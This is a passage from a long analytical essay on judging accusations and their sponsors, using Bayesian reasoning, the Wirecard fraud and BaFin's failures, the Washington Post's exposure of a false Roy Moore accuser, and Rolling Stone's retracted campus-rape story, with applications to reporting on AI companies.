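Sacks has complained about the money behind AI's critics, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that he has an AI super PAC of his own. The critics do have corporate funding, though. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* notes that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group formed to oppose Leading the Future.

Johnston's interests matter little for the findings that other people can check. Anyone could open the Acutus code in a browser, and Leading the Future confirmed the most doubtful connection. His interests matter more for his claim that over a third of the site's articles read like paid advocacy, because that was his own judgement and a neutral reader might have classified some of them differently.

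### What a hidden sponsor changes

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that Social Circle is a serious threat to privacy, and then sees an article by a privacy specialist who says it is. An independent specialist might write that article 40% of the time if the claim were true and 10% of the time if it were false. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The likelihood ratio is 4, so the reader's estimate rises to 80%.

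The reader then learns that Facebook's agency had recruited the specialist. An agency with a budget could probably find somebody to sign the article, perhaps 90% of the time if the claim were true and 75% if it were false. The ratio falls to 1.2, and her belief in the claim falls to 55%, roughly where it began. Discovering the sponsor removes most of the support the article had added, but it doesn't show that Google's feature was harmless.

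Concealment might count against the claim as well, since a company with a good case could make it openly. But readers discount criticism from a competitor even when it is correct, so companies have a reason to hide behind other people whether or not their claims are true. If companies hid their part in 40% of campaigns based on true claims and 50% of those based on false ones, the likelihood ratio would be 0.8, and belief in the claim would fall from 55% to 49%. Rotenberg's opinion of Social Circle is a much better reason to doubt the accusation than Facebook's secrecy, because he was judging what Google had done.

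The messenger's identity matters far more when the claim depends on it, as it did with the invented victims of a ChatGPT data theft. John Doomer's threats were evidence about AI's critics only if a critic wrote them, so they would no longer be such evidence if an industry group were proven to have run the account.

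## Wirecard, 2015 to 2020: a regulator that took true reports for an attack

Companies do sometimes suffer covert attacks, so officials have reason to listen when one claims to be the victim. Wirecard, a German payments company that had just joined the country's main share index, made that claim after the *Financial Times* (FT) reported that one of its executives was suspected of using forged contracts. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, took the claim seriously. In February 2019 it banned investors from placing new bets against Wirecard's shares, and in April it filed a criminal complaint against two FT journalists. Sixteen months after the ban, Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist.

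### What the reporters had

Wirecard processed card payments for merchants. It said partner companies did the processing in countries where it had no licence, and large sums from this business were supposedly held in trust accounts.

Dan McCrum of the Financial Times began publishing doubts about Wirecard's accounts in 2015, working at first from public documents. The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) lists what he and his colleagues found. In one deal, Wirecard agreed to pay €330 million for a group of Indian payment businesses whose main assets had been valued at €46 million a year earlier.

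A company may overpay for an acquisition out of bad judgement, but McCrum later told a German parliamentary inquiry why a dishonest one might do it on purpose. The *Sondervotum* (2021), a draft dissenting report by the opposition parties FDP, Linke and Grüne, includes his testimony. Auditors expect profits to turn into cash, so a company that invents profits also has to explain where the cash went. In McCrum's example, it buys a small firm for €10 million and tells shareholders that it paid €40 million, which removes €30 million of imaginary cash from the books. The next year it has more imaginary cash to remove, so the purchases have to keep growing.

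The strongest early documents came from Pav Gill, a former lawyer for Wirecard in Singapore. The FT used them in three articles between 30 January and 7 February 2019. According to ESMA, they included a preliminary report by the law firm Rajah & Tann, which pointed to "serious offences of forgery and/or of falsification of accounts". Wirecard had commissioned the firm's investigation itself, so readers could take the finding seriously without trusting Gill, the FT or any investor. But the report was preliminary and dealt with Asian subsidiaries. The suspicious transfers that the FT described came to about $37 million, far too little to prove that the whole group was a sham.

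Better evidence of that came in the spring, when internal documents showed that three partner companies had supplied 95% of Wirecard's operating profit in 2016 and over half its revenue. Reporters who visited partners' addresses in the Philippines and Dubai found tiny offices or none.

### Why the conspiracy story was believable

Wirecard answered that short sellers and journalists were working together to bring down its share price. A short seller borrows shares, sells them at, say, €100, buys them back at €80 and returns them, keeping €20 less fees. The profit is the same whether the news that lowered the price was true or false, and some short sellers spread falsehoods.

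Wirecard could also point to the conduct of some of its critics. In 2008 two of them, Straub and Bosler, had bet against the shares without disclosing it. The FDP, Linke and Grüne describe how public attention then moved from the company's alleged payments for illegal gambling to the accusers' profits. In February 2016 short sellers published a dossier of about a hundred pages under the name Zatarra, a firm that had never published research before. They hid their identities and stood to gain if the share price fell, so the dossier met part of the definition of a coordinated reputational attack, whether or not its contents were true.

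BaFin therefore had good reason to ask whether anyone had broken disclosure rules or traded on advance knowledge of an article. Its officials went wrong when they treated the answer as if it also showed whether Wirecard's accounts were accurate.

### Motive treated as rebuttal

Jochem Damberg, who had supervised Wirecard's banking subsidiary at BaFin, told the inquiry that two Wirecard executives had rejected the allegations and explained them quite plausibly. Matthias Hauer, a member of parliament, asked what the explanation was. "Ja, Shortseller," Damberg replied. When pressed, he said that short sellers were trying to manipulate the share price with negative figures about the group.

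This explained why someone might publish the allegations, but to refute them, Wirecard would have had to produce genuine contracts, customers who remembered signing them, and banks that held the money.

Proof of the motive should have changed very little. Suppose short sellers are behind 80% of true allegations of accounting fraud and 90% of false ones. These figures are invented, like those in the two later calculations about the banks and KPMG. The likelihood ratio is 0.89, so learning that short sellers are behind an allegation lowers the probability that it is true from 50% to 47%. Even that drop may be too large, because short sellers lose money when the price rises and so have a reason to study a company's accounts carefully before they bet against it.

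ESMA found that some members of BaFin's market abuse team had traded in Wirecard securities, so the short sellers were not the only ones with a financial motive. BaFin therefore had reason to tighten its rules on conflicts of interest, but neither its employees' trades nor the short sellers' positions showed whether Wirecard had the cash it reported.

Officials who had accepted the story of an attack also passed on information selectively. When Wirecard's finance chief called to complain that hedge funds might be driving down the share price, Damberg forwarded the complaint to BaFin's securities supervisors. He did not forward them a 2016 memo in which an official at Germany's central bank had summarised McCrum's articles. He explained that he believed they already knew about the accusations.

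The securities supervisors wrote a report on Zatarra for the finance ministry, with one short paragraph on the allegations and most of the rest on market manipulation. They also said that because the suspects were mostly Israeli and British citizens, an "insider ring" could not be ruled out. Fahmi Quadir, a short seller who testified to the inquiry, called the idea an antisemitic trope. Shared nationality is very poor evidence of collusion, and it has no bearing on whether a contract is forged.

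The evidence behind the ban was worse. On 15 February 2019 a Munich prosecutor sent BaFin a fax based on a call with Wirecard's lawyer, who was relaying what Jan Marsalek, a Wirecard executive, had told him. Marsalek claimed that the news agency Bloomberg had demanded €6 million from Wirecard and would otherwise accept an offer from the FT to join in the negative coverage. The prosecutor added that a whistleblower from Singapore was flying to London on a ticket that Matthew Earl, one of the short sellers behind Zatarra, had indirectly paid for, and that Wirecard expected a new attack that day. BaFin imposed the ban three days later, for two months. The dissenting report calls the extortion story an invention and identifies its two sources as Marsalek and a British drug dealer convicted of money laundering.

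Without disproving the fax, BaFin could have seen how little it could settle. Even if Earl had bought the ticket and Bloomberg had also been corrupt, Rajah & Tann's findings would have been the same.

The three parties also make a milder version of this error. They write that either Wirecard was a fraud on an unheard-of scale or short sellers and respected journalists were conspiring against it, and that only one of these incredible stories could have been true. But short sellers can conspire against a company that really is a fraud. BaFin could have investigated both possibilities without treating evidence for one as evidence against the other.

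### What BaFin did right, and what the public saw

On the day of the fax, BaFin asked the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a private body that carried out initial checks of company accounts in Germany, to examine Wirecard's report for the first half of 2018. It based the request on the FT's articles and described the newspaper as a source "perceived to be trustworthy". BETTER FINANCE (2020), an investors' group, therefore exaggerates when it writes that BaFin's only apparent reaction to the FT was to sue.

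BaFin also had limited powers. Germany's finance ministry pointed out that BaFin supervised only Wirecard's bank, not the whole group. ESMA had given the ban on short selling a favourable opinion in 2019. ESMA's later review can't be counted as an independent verdict on the ban, because it dealt with the supervision of accounts and didn't assess the decision on short selling.

Investors knew about the ban, but BaFin did not announce the examination, so in early 2019 it looked as though the regulator had taken sides. According to ESMA, BaFin had never made such an examination public until August 2020, after Wirecard had collapsed.

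BaFin also required less evidence to act against Wirecard's critics than to act against Wirecard, when it should have required more. It took public action against the critics based on a third-hand story from the company they were accusing, while a law firm's report led only to questions, which Wirecard could decline to answer.

### Everyone relied on someone else

FREP's examiners knew about the FT's articles on the three partners in spring 2019, but did not widen their examination to cover them until October. They told ESMA they had seen "divergent signals": German newspapers had given the articles little coverage, the share price had hardly moved, the Japanese company SoftBank planned to invest €900 million in Wirecard's bonds, and BaFin had filed its complaint against the journalists.

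These four reasons to doubt the FT were far from independent. McCrum testified that many investors had assumed the regulators would have noticed anything seriously wrong. The share price therefore partly reflected trust in BaFin and FREP, yet FREP treated it as a reason to trust Wirecard. As ESMA emphasises, BaFin's complaint concerned market manipulation and did not cover whether the FT was right. SoftBank may have made its own enquiries, but FREP only assumed so, because investors usually do.

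Meanwhile, BaFin was leaving the review of Wirecard's accounts to FREP. BaFin's market abuse and accounting teams both said they had not known about the spring articles, although BaFin had access to the FT. Wirecard's auditor, EY, approved the 2018 accounts in April 2019, which reassured people further. None of this shows that anybody had asked the banks whether they held the money.

Other warnings got lost. The FDP, Linke and Grüne mention a list of suspicious payments that Commerzbank sent out eight days after the ban. Of the 345 payments listed, 343 were on accounts at Wirecard's bank. The inquiry received the list from Germany's anti-money-laundering unit with the contents blacked out.

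### The checks that would have settled it

| Check | Who could make it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the banks directly to confirm the trust balances | EY | In June 2020 the banks told EY that the confirmations were forged |
| Call the customers that a partner supposedly served | Anyone with the list | The FT did so in 2019: of 34, eight had closed before the supposed business and 15 had never heard of the partner |
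| Visit the partners' offices | Anyone | The FT did so and found tiny offices or none |
| Follow up the law firm's findings | FREP | It obtained the reports but treated the sums as too small to matter |
| Talk to a whistleblower who wrote to FREP in 2016 | FREP | The whistleblower offered to talk; FREP thought confidentiality rules prevented it |

The eight closed businesses are stronger evidence than the 15 that did not recognise the partner's name. A closed business has no card payments to handle, but the 15 may simply not have known which company handled theirs.

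FREP's reason for setting aside the law firm's findings, that the sums were small for a company with €1.5 billion in turnover, was also weak. If employees had forged contracts, even for small sums, FREP had less reason to trust the other papers that Wirecard gave it. In 2016 FREP had closed an earlier examination, relying partly on a one-page report from an outside firm that Wirecard had hired. ESMA found that the report was unsigned and addressed to nobody.

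The bank check would have made most of the argument about motives unnecessary, because people with opposite opinions of short sellers would have ended up close together. Suppose a bank denies holding an account in 98% of cases where the company has invented it, and by mistake in 1% of cases where it is real. A denial then has a likelihood ratio of 98. It would raise an official's estimate of the chance of fraud from 5% to 84%, or from 50% to 99%. If the bank confirmed the balance, the 50% estimate would drop to 2%.

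This works only if the question goes directly to the bank and the bank replies directly, because a company that has forged its accounts can forge a letter too. EY was the obvious body to ask, but FREP could not speak to EY without Wirecard's permission. FREP requested that permission in April 2019 and did not pursue it until May 2020. ESMA thought that FREP and BaFin may have lacked the powers to obtain what they needed from auditors. Even so, BaFin could have publicly pressed for direct confirmation, which an honest company would have had good reason to supply.

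### The KPMG audit and the missing €1.9 billion

In October 2019, after the FT published the customer list, Wirecard hired the accountants KPMG for a special investigation. FREP decided to wait for the result. In March 2020, Wirecard announced that KPMG had so far found no sign of manipulation. When the report came out in April, the company again claimed that KPMG had found nothing incriminating.

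Hauer (2020) later told parliament, in *Rede zum Fall Wirecard am 02.07.2020*, that anyone could read on page 16 that about €1 billion was missing from trust accounts. KPMG had said only that it could not verify that the money was there.

An investigator who can't find proof of fraud has not necessarily cleared the company. Suppose an honest company has a 5% chance of failing to prove its bank balances to an investigator within six months, and a company that invented them has a 70% chance. Failure is then 14 times as likely if the company invented its balances, so it raises the probability of fraud from 50% to 93%. Wirecard presented this strong evidence against it as if it cleared the company. BaFin recognised that the announcements were misleading and in June filed a complaint against Wirecard for market manipulation.

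On 16 June EY told Wirecard that the banks had said the confirmations for €1.9 billion were forged. Wirecard said on 22 June that the money probably did not exist, and three days later it filed for insolvency.

Markus Braun, the former chief executive, went on trial in Munich with two other former managers in December 2022. He says that the partner business was real and that Marsalek, who disappeared in 2020, and others diverted the profits without his knowledge. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* reports that in September 2026 the presiding judge, Markus Födisch, called this theory "speculation" and said that the court had found no indication that the business existed. Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026) reports that the verdict is planned for 14 January 2027, after more than 300 days of hearings. The court still has to decide who was guilty of what, but the €1.9 billion was missing from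 the accounts even if Braun's defence is true.

### What the false dismissal cost

Moechel's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard* (2026) puts the damage from the collapse at about €24 billion, roughly the company's peak market value. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München* (2026) reports that 50,000 shareholders will probably get nothing back.

BaFin should not be blamed for all of that. Anyone who already owned shares in January 2019 would have lost heavily even if the fraud had come out then. For shares sold later, the delay mostly shifted the loss from seller to buyer. The clearest additional loss was the new money that Wirecard raised and could not repay. Landgraf writes in *Finanzpolitischer Patriotismus* that the company carried on for almost 18 more months and raised billions. The insolvency came 512 days, or nearly 17 months, after the first article based on Gill's documents.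 It came about five years after McCrum's first articles, but the early evidence was weaker, so a regulator could more reasonably have missed the fraud.

The accusers were harmed too. Gill had left Wirecard under pressure in 2018, before any of his documents appeared, and did not reveal his name publicly until 2021. McCrum told the inquiry about hacking, surveillance and attempts at intimidation around the company. The FDP, Linke and Grüne write that people working for Wirecard's leaders spied on critics and physically attacked them. Prosecutors did not drop the case against the two FT journalists until September 2020, more than two months after the insolvency. Figures for investors' losses leave out these harms, as well as the warnings that other employees may have kept to themselves after seeing a regulator report journalists to prosecutors.

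The inquiry heard about a hundred witnesses. Its members disagreed about whom to blame, and both sides had valid arguments as well as political motives. BloombergQuint's *German Siege Mentality Blamed for Failures in Wirecard Scandal* reports that opposition parties wanted to highlight the finance ministry's failures in an election year, when the minister, Olaf Scholz, was running for chancellor. Cansel Kiziltepe, one of Scholz's fellow Social Democrats, stressed instead that EY "could and should have noticed" the fraud, according to the Daily Herald.

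### How far this applies to AI companies

Wirecard's critics and defenders disagreed about a question that a bank with no stake in the outcome could answer yes or no. Some allegations against AI companies are nearly as easy to check. Former employees held copies of OpenAI's exit agreements, and the edit history of the German wiki was on a server that OpenAI did not control. A company that responds to such claims by describing its accusers' funding answers them as poorly as Wirecard did.

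No bank can confirm that a chief executive is honest or that a future system will be safe. When a claim rests mainly on the speaker's word, his motives are relevant evidence. Jacob Coxon's account of what executives say in private is such a claim, so it was fairer to ask who paid for his publicity than to ask the same about Gill, whose documents could be checked without him. But those questions should not have replaced questions to the executives.

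Many disputes about AI fall between these extremes, such as whether a company ran a safety test before a release, what the result was, or when managers learned of an incident. The accused company usually holds the records, whereas Wirecard's claims could be checked with a bank it didn't own. An outside investigator therefore depends on the company for access, and readers need to know what the investigator asked for and did not receive. A finding of "no evidence of misconduct" carries much weight only if the investigator searched the test logs and internal messages, rather than seeing only what the company chose to show.

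The Wirecard case proves that a company can use a conspiracy story to hide a fraud. But the case is famous partly because the accusers were right, so it is weak evidence of how often companies that complain of a conspiracy are guilty.

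## How newsrooms check an accuser: The Washington Post in 2017 and Rolling Stone in 2014

BaFin could have settled most of the argument about Wirecard by having someone ask a bank. Reporters often have only one person's memory of something that happened in private, so they have to start by checking that person. In November 2017, reporters at *The Washington Post* checked a woman who said a Senate candidate had made her pregnant when she was 15. They found that she appeared to work for a group that tries to embarrass journalists, and the paper did not print her allegation. Three years earlier, *Rolling Stone* had printed a student's account of a gang rape without making similar checks, and it withdrew the account 16 days later.

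### A false accuser at the Post

On 9 November 2017 the *Post* reported that several women had accused Roy Moore, the Republican Senate candidate in Alabama, of pursuing them when they were teenagers, one of them when she was 14. Moore denied doing anything improper. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Woman approached Washington Post with false tale about Roy Moore* (2017) carries the *Post*'s account of what happened next. Early the next morning Beth Reinhard, one of the reporters, received an email from a "Lindsay James", who hinted that she knew something about Moore and wanted protection. When Reinhard asked for more information before agreeing to meet, the woman gave her name as Jaime Phillips.

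They met on 21 November in a restaurant at a Virginia shopping mall. Phillips, who was 41, said that Moore had begun a secret sexual relationship with her in 1992 and had driven her to Mississippi for an abortion. The outline of her account fitted the public record, since a woman of 41 could have been 15 in 1992 and Moore had become a county judge that year. This was weak evidence, because anyone inventing a story can look up the same facts. Reinhard asked for documents and said the paper would have to check her account. Phillips kept asking her to guarantee that Moore would lose the election.

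Back in the newsroom, Reinhard noticed that Phillips's mobile number had an Alabama area code, though Phillips had said she lived in Alabama for only one summer as a teenager. This was weak evidence, since people have out-of-state numbers for many reasons, but it justified another call.

Phillips had also said that she saw the news about Moore on a break room television at her job with NFM Lending in Westchester County, New York. Reinhard called the company, which said that nobody named Jaime Phillips worked there. Her statement about her employer was false, and she could not have misremembered where she worked. But this did not prove that she had lied about Moore, because a woman frightened of exposure might lie about her employer.

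Alice Crites, a researcher at the paper, then found a fundraising page from May on which a Jaime Phillips announced that she was moving to New York to work "in the conservative media movement". The name is common, so the page might have belonged to someone else, but it listed two donations, and the name on one matched that of Phillips's daughter in public records.

Phillips had by now asked to deal with a different reporter, Stephanie McCrummen. They met on 22 November while McCrummen's colleagues filmed from the next table. McCrummen asked for photo identification, and Phillips showed her a Georgia driving licence. McCrummen then produced a printout of the fundraising page and told Phillips that the camera was running. Phillips said she had hoped for a job at the Daily Caller, a conservative news site, but it had fallen through. She said Kathy Johnson had interviewed her there. The site's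 executive editor later said it employed no one of that name. Phillips ended the interview and left.

Five days later, reporters watched her walk into the offices of Project Veritas, a group that runs undercover stings. Its job advertisement that spring had asked for people who could "adopt an alias persona". Its founder, James O'Keefe, would not say whether she worked for him. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Endeavor to infiltrate Washington Post dates back months* (2017) reports that she had been joining journalists' and other networking groups since July. The *Post* was describing its own success, but it had a recording, saved messages and the fundraising page to support its account.

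All of these checks examined Phillips herself rather than her allegation against Moore. That was reasonable because, unlike Wirecard's accusers, she had offered only her word. Besides suggesting a motive, the reporters caught her making false statements about matters they could check.

They were lucky, too, because Phillips had given her real name and left the page online. A more careful impostor with the same story might have passed every check on her identity. But she would still have had to answer Reinhard's request for documents, and the Post could have looked for the aunt she claimed to have stayed with in Alabama or members of the church youth group where she claimed to have met Moore. Asking for corroboration is better protection than looking for slips because it works even when the liar doesn't make any.

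Martin Baron, the *Post*'s executive editor, said that Project Veritas clearly meant to publicise the conversation if the paper fell for the trap. That could have harmed Moore's other accusers more than the *Post*, since his supporters could have cited one invented story as a reason to disbelieve all the women. Some were already trying to discredit the women in other ways. A Twitter account falsely claimed that a *Post* reporter had offered a woman $1,000 to accuse Moore, and an Alabama pastor received a voicemail from a man pretending to be a *Post* reporter offering money.

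### The account Rolling Stone printed

Sabrina Rubin Erdely, a *Rolling Stone* writer, wanted a single case that would show what rape on campus was like. In July 2014 an employee of the University of Virginia put her in touch with a student whom the magazine called Jackie. Jackie said that in September 2012 a fellow lifeguard at the university pool had taken her to a party at the Phi Kappa Psi fraternity and had coached seven men as they raped her. Erdely's article, "A Rape on Campus", appeared on 19 November 2014.

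After the retraction, the magazine asked Columbia University's journalism school to find out what went wrong. The three investigators had access to Erdely's notes and drafts and were paid only their expenses, according to *How Columbia Journalism School conducted this investigation* in Columbia Journalism Review. Their 2015 report, *Rolling Stone’s investigation*, also in Columbia Journalism Review, identifies the three omissions that mattered most.

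| What the magazine left out | What it did instead | What it would have learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to the three friends who met Jackie that night | Printed their supposed words, which came only from her, under false names | All three deny saying them. She had told them her date was a classmate called Haven Monahan, whom the police could not trace |
| Identifying the lifeguard | Called him "Drew" | A lifeguard with the first name she used did exist, but he did not belong to the fraternity, and police found nothing to link him to an assault |
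| Giving the fraternity the date and details | Asked, "Can you comment?" | The fraternity says it held no party that night and that none of its members worked as a lifeguard |

Steve Coll, one of the investigators, told Columbia Journalism Review that the magazine's handling of Jackie's friends was the most serious failure. Two of them recalled her saying that night that several men had forced her to perform oral sex, so she did make an accusation at the time, though it differed from the one in the magazine. Another part of the story would have failed a check with one friend, Ryan Duffin, who would have told Erdely that he had never refused to talk to *Rolling Stone*. Jackie had described this refusal to Erdely in detail, and the magazine printed it as a quotation. Erdely later said she would have switched to another case at once if she had known this conversation was invented.

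The Charlottesville police interviewed about 70 people and found no substantive basis for the published account. Their chief added that this did not rule out that something terrible had happened to Jackie that night. Parts of the published story are almost certainly false, but nobody has established what happened.

Erdely held back largely because she was afraid of losing her source. Jackie stopped answering messages for about two weeks when Erdely pressed her for the lifeguard's surname. Phillips had been difficult too, refusing to let Reinhard bring a colleague and threatening to take her story to another paper. This is poor evidence either way, because a frightened victim and an impostor both have reason to limit what a reporter can find out. Whether the reporter keeps checking matters more. The *Post* used sources it could consult without Phillips's permission. *Rolling Stone* could have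 done the same, because Jackie never asked it to stay away from her friends and even suggested asking the fraternity for a list of its members.

### Support that all came from one person

The editors thought they had more than Jackie's word. A university employee had recommended her and had mentioned her case to a Senate committee. A former suitemate confirmed that Jackie had told her of a gang rape. The university was looking into the fraternity, partly because it had heard of two other victims. The magazine's fact-checker believed that the university considered the story true.

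All of it came from Jackie. The employee and the suitemate were repeating what she had told them, and she was the only source for the two other women. The university had listened to her without reaching a conclusion. The suitemate's account did show that Jackie had not made the story up for the magazine, because Jackie had told her of the rape in January 2013, well before speaking to Erdely.

Erdely added to the risk of picking a false account by choosing the most shocking one. She knew of other rapes at the university that had gone through its disciplinary process, but none was as shocking as the one Jackie described. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 in every 100 accounts of rape are false, and that 40% of the false accounts but only 4% of the true ones are as dramatic as Jackie's. Out of 100 accounts, 2 false and 3.8 true ones would then be dramatic enough, so a writer choosing among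 them would have a 34% chance (2/5.8) of picking a false one. An editor who wants the most alarming story available should check it more thoroughly than an ordinary one.

*Rolling Stone* had enough staff and time. Its fact-checker noticed that Duffin's quotation had come from Jackie, and asked in the margin whether anyone could confirm it with him. Sean Woods, the story's editor, and Erdely decided to leave it unchanged. Woods also cut a sentence telling readers that Jackie had refused to give the lifeguard's full name. Will Dana, the managing editor, said nobody had told him that the magazine had not confirmed that the lifeguard existed.

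### Why seeming honest proves little

Everyone at the magazine who dealt with Jackie found her convincing. The fact-checker spent more than four hours on the phone with her and was impressed that she corrected mistakes and described the scene vividly. "I did not have doubt," the checker said. Woods relied on Erdely's opinion that Jackie was credible.

Such impressions are only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, combined experiments in which 24,483 people judged, without special training or equipment, whether someone was lying. They were right 54% of the time, accepting 61% of the true statements but spotting only 47% of the lies.

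Finding an accuser believable therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 0.61/0.53, or 1.15. It should raise the probability that she is telling the truth from 50% to 53.5%. If Erdely, Woods and the checker had each formed an independent impression, the three together would have raised it to 60%, but Woods's impression was second-hand.

Experience doesn't seem to help much either. In *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008), Bond and DePaulo found that people hardly differ in their ability to detect lies, and that luck could explain the best judges' scores. Speakers differ far more in how honest they seem, whether or not they are lying. Three listeners may therefore make the same mistake about one person. A reporter whom an editor trusts to spot liars probably has no special ability to do so.

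Most of these experiments used low-stakes lies, and it may be easier to tell whether people are lying when more is at stake. In *Detecting True Lies* (2004), Samantha Mann, Aldert Vrij and Ray Bull showed British police officers clips of real suspects, some of them accused of murder. The officers were right about 65% of the time. They believed roughly 64% of the true statements and 34% of the lies, a ratio of 1.9. If a statement had a 50% chance of being true, learning that an officer believed it would raise that chance to 65%. That is an improvement, but a single document or witness can provide much stronger evidence.

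Interviewers do best when they have evidence the speaker doesn't know they have. Maria Hartwig and colleagues (2006) had police trainees question suspects in a wallet theft, half of whom were guilty. Trainees who had learned to hold back the evidence until the suspect had given a full account told liars from truth-tellers 85% of the time, against 56% for the rest. McCrummen used a similar method when she brought the printout and let Phillips talk before producing it. The method works because the interviewer can compare the answers with a record, and it has little to do with reading faces.

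Seeming dishonest is just as unreliable a sign. Trauma can damage memory, so an honest victim may contradict herself. An honest engineer may also contradict himself when describing a meeting from two years ago. A reporter who drops a source for seeming evasive risks dismissing a true account on evidence barely better than a guess.

### What the story cost

*Rolling Stone* faced three defamation suits.

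| Who sued | What they asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nicole Eramo, an associate dean at the university | $7.5 million | A jury awarded $3 million in November 2016; the magazine appealed, then settled for an undisclosed sum |
| The university's chapter of Phi Kappa Psi | $25 million | $1.65 million settlement in June 2017 |
| Three members of the fraternity | Damages | A judge dismissed the suit, an appeal court revived it, and the magazine settled for an undisclosed sum |

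Virginia Magazine's *Rolling Stone settles with Phi Kappa Psi* reports the outcome of the first two lawsuits, and Spin reports that of the third. The $1.65 million settlement is the only payment whose size is public. Adding the $3 million a jury awarded Eramo gives $4.65 million, which is a fair measure of the damage based on the verdict and one settlement, but the magazine may have paid her less. The total excludes the magazine's own legal fees.

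Thoet (2016), in *Jury awards UVA administrator $3 million over Rolling Stone article*, reports that $2 million of Eramo's award was for Erdely's statements and $1 million was for republishing the article on 5 December. The magazine posted its note withdrawing Jackie's account that day, so a publisher that leaves a discredited story online under a warning may be liable for it again.

Many false stories never lead to a court award. To find for Eramo, the jury had to decide that the magazine and Erdely knew their statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were true. Fortune (2016) reports that the judge told jurors a lack of research was not enough. A newspaper that makes an honest but careless mistake about someone in Eramo's position may pay nothing, though the person it accused suffers just as much.

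Winning damages doesn't make up for all the harm an article causes. Eramo, who had worked to prevent sexual assault, testified that after the article appeared she received threats and could no longer do that work, according to Shapiro (2016), in *Jury awards $3 million in damages to U-Va. dean*. Derek Kravitz, another of the Columbia investigators, wrote in Columbia Journalism Review's *Failures like Rolling Stone’s do not happen in every newsroom* (2023) that the story ruined the careers of its reporter and editor.

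The Columbia investigators also thought the magazine might have spread the idea that many women invent rape allegations. Alex Pinkleton, a student and rape survivor whom Erdely had interviewed, expected it to be harder to persuade people at the university to take the subject seriously. Kravitz wrote eight years later that the story had increased public scepticism about genuine reports. All of them were well placed to judge, but none had counted the people who stayed silent, so the size of this harm is unknown. The investigators cite a research estimate that 2% to 8% of reported rape allegations are false. One retracted article is no reason to revise that estimate, though readers understandably became more sceptical.

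### Rules for using unnamed sources

News agencies have written rules that would have stopped both stories. Reuters' *Standards & Values* allows a story based on one anonymous source only in exceptional cases. The source must be trusted and have direct knowledge, and the reporter needs special authorisation. The Associated Press's *Telling the Story* lets reporters use an unnamed source only for information that is vital to the report and unavailable any other way, and not for opinion or speculation. The source must be reliable and in a position to know. A manager must learn who the source is and approve the use, and the agency normally requires a second source.

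Potter points out in *Everything-but-the-kitchen-sink* that the reporter almost always knows who these anonymous sources are. Readers get only a description, which the Associated Press expects to include why the source wanted anonymity and, where relevant, the source's motive for talking. With that information, readers could have judged how much to believe the unnamed employees and investors in stories about OpenAI.

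The Associated Press makes an exception to its second-source rule for an authoritative figure whose information is "so detailed that there is no question of its accuracy". Free Speech Center's *AP fires reporter, reviews sourcing rules after Poland missile strike error* describes how the agency reminded staff of this wording in 2022 after wrongly reporting that Russian missiles had struck Poland. The exception relies too much on detail, because someone making up a story can supply as much of it as anyone wants. Jackie remembered that the bedroom clock had read 12:52, and she described a glass table smashing under her. Detail becomes evidence only when somebody checks it, as the fraternity did when it compared its membership list with the pool's employment records.

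A manager's approval doesn't guarantee much either if he doesn't know what is missing. Dana approved a story without knowing that nobody had found "Drew". The reporter can fix this with little effort by giving the editor a written list of everything she tried to confirm and couldn't.

### Checking an insider

The two cases suggest that a reporter dealing with somebody who claims to have worked at an AI company needs proof of who the person is and where he worked. Reinhard could call NFM Lending because Phillips wasn't accusing it of anything, but calling an AI company to ask whether a particular engineer works there may reveal who the whistleblower is. A payslip, an offer letter or a former colleague whom the reporter finds herself can establish both without identifying him to the company.

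She should then ask for records made at the time. Walt Bogdanich, who reported on campus rape for *The New York Times*, told the Columbia investigators that he looked for hospital records, emergency calls and messages sent immediately after an assault. An engineer might have a message he sent to a friend on the evening his manager overruled him. The reporter should ask early, because records may not be kept. Jackie's phone records from September 2012 could have shown a great deal, but by the time the police requested them, the phone company no longer had them. The reporter also has to authenticate whatever she receives, as Vox did when it asked OpenAI about exit papers the company had signed.

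Reporters should find and approach witnesses themselves. Erdely relied on Jackie to put her in touch with Duffin, so she heard an invented refusal instead of his account.

Reuters tells its journalists to "try to disprove as well as prove your story". For Rolling Stone's story about an alleged campus rape, that would have meant looking for evidence that the fraternity held no party that night. For an allegation that a company skipped a safety test, it would mean asking whether anyone ran the test, who did, and where the results would be. A claim deserves more belief when a serious attempt to disprove it has failed than when it has only gained supporters.

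Kristen Lombardi, who spent a year and a half reporting on campus rape for the Center for Public Integrity, told women in advance that she would need documents and would have to speak to everyone involved, including the accused. She let them choose the time and pace of the interviews and was prepared to walk away if a woman wasn't ready. A nervous insider deserves the same warning, since his job may be at risk.

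The accused need enough detail to show that an accusation is wrong. The university had told Phi Kappa Psi about an assault in mid-September, but Jackie had given Erdely the date of 28 September. Erdely asked the fraternity only for comment, without giving that date, so it had no reason to check that night. Reporters sometimes withhold details because they fear the subject will publish its own version first, though the investigators saw no sign of that risk here. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz took that risk with a much more powerful subject, interviewing Sam Altman several times before they published.

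The subject of an article has a right to reply to its allegations, but not to read it before publication. Reuters forbids its journalists to submit stories to sources for vetting, but a reporter can list every date, figure and act she plans to allege without sharing her draft. In 2026, OpenAI complained that it could not answer a report on its agents without reading it. Whether the complaint was fair depended on how many such details OpenAI had already received. The Associated Press requires reporters to allow reasonable time for a reply and, if they can't reach someone, to describe their efforts.

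Some mistakes will get through anyway, and Reuters promises to correct its own promptly and clearly. *Rolling Stone* responded promptly, but in its first note it said that its trust in Jackie had been "misplaced", which blamed a source for the magazine's own failure to check her account. In the revised note, it still said that her friends and fellow activists "strongly supported her account", which implied that they knew what had happened. It would have been more accurate to say that they believed her, and that the magazine had never spoken to the three friends who saw her that night.

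## What the law asks of a report, and how often reports prove true

Most whistleblower laws protect people who had reasonable grounds for what they reported, even if it later proves wrong. An engineer who thinks her company is hiding a danger usually can't investigate it as thoroughly as *The Washington Post* investigated Jaime Phillips. She may have seen one test result and sat in one meeting. If the law protected her only when she turned out to be right, reporting would mean risking her job on facts that her employer controls.

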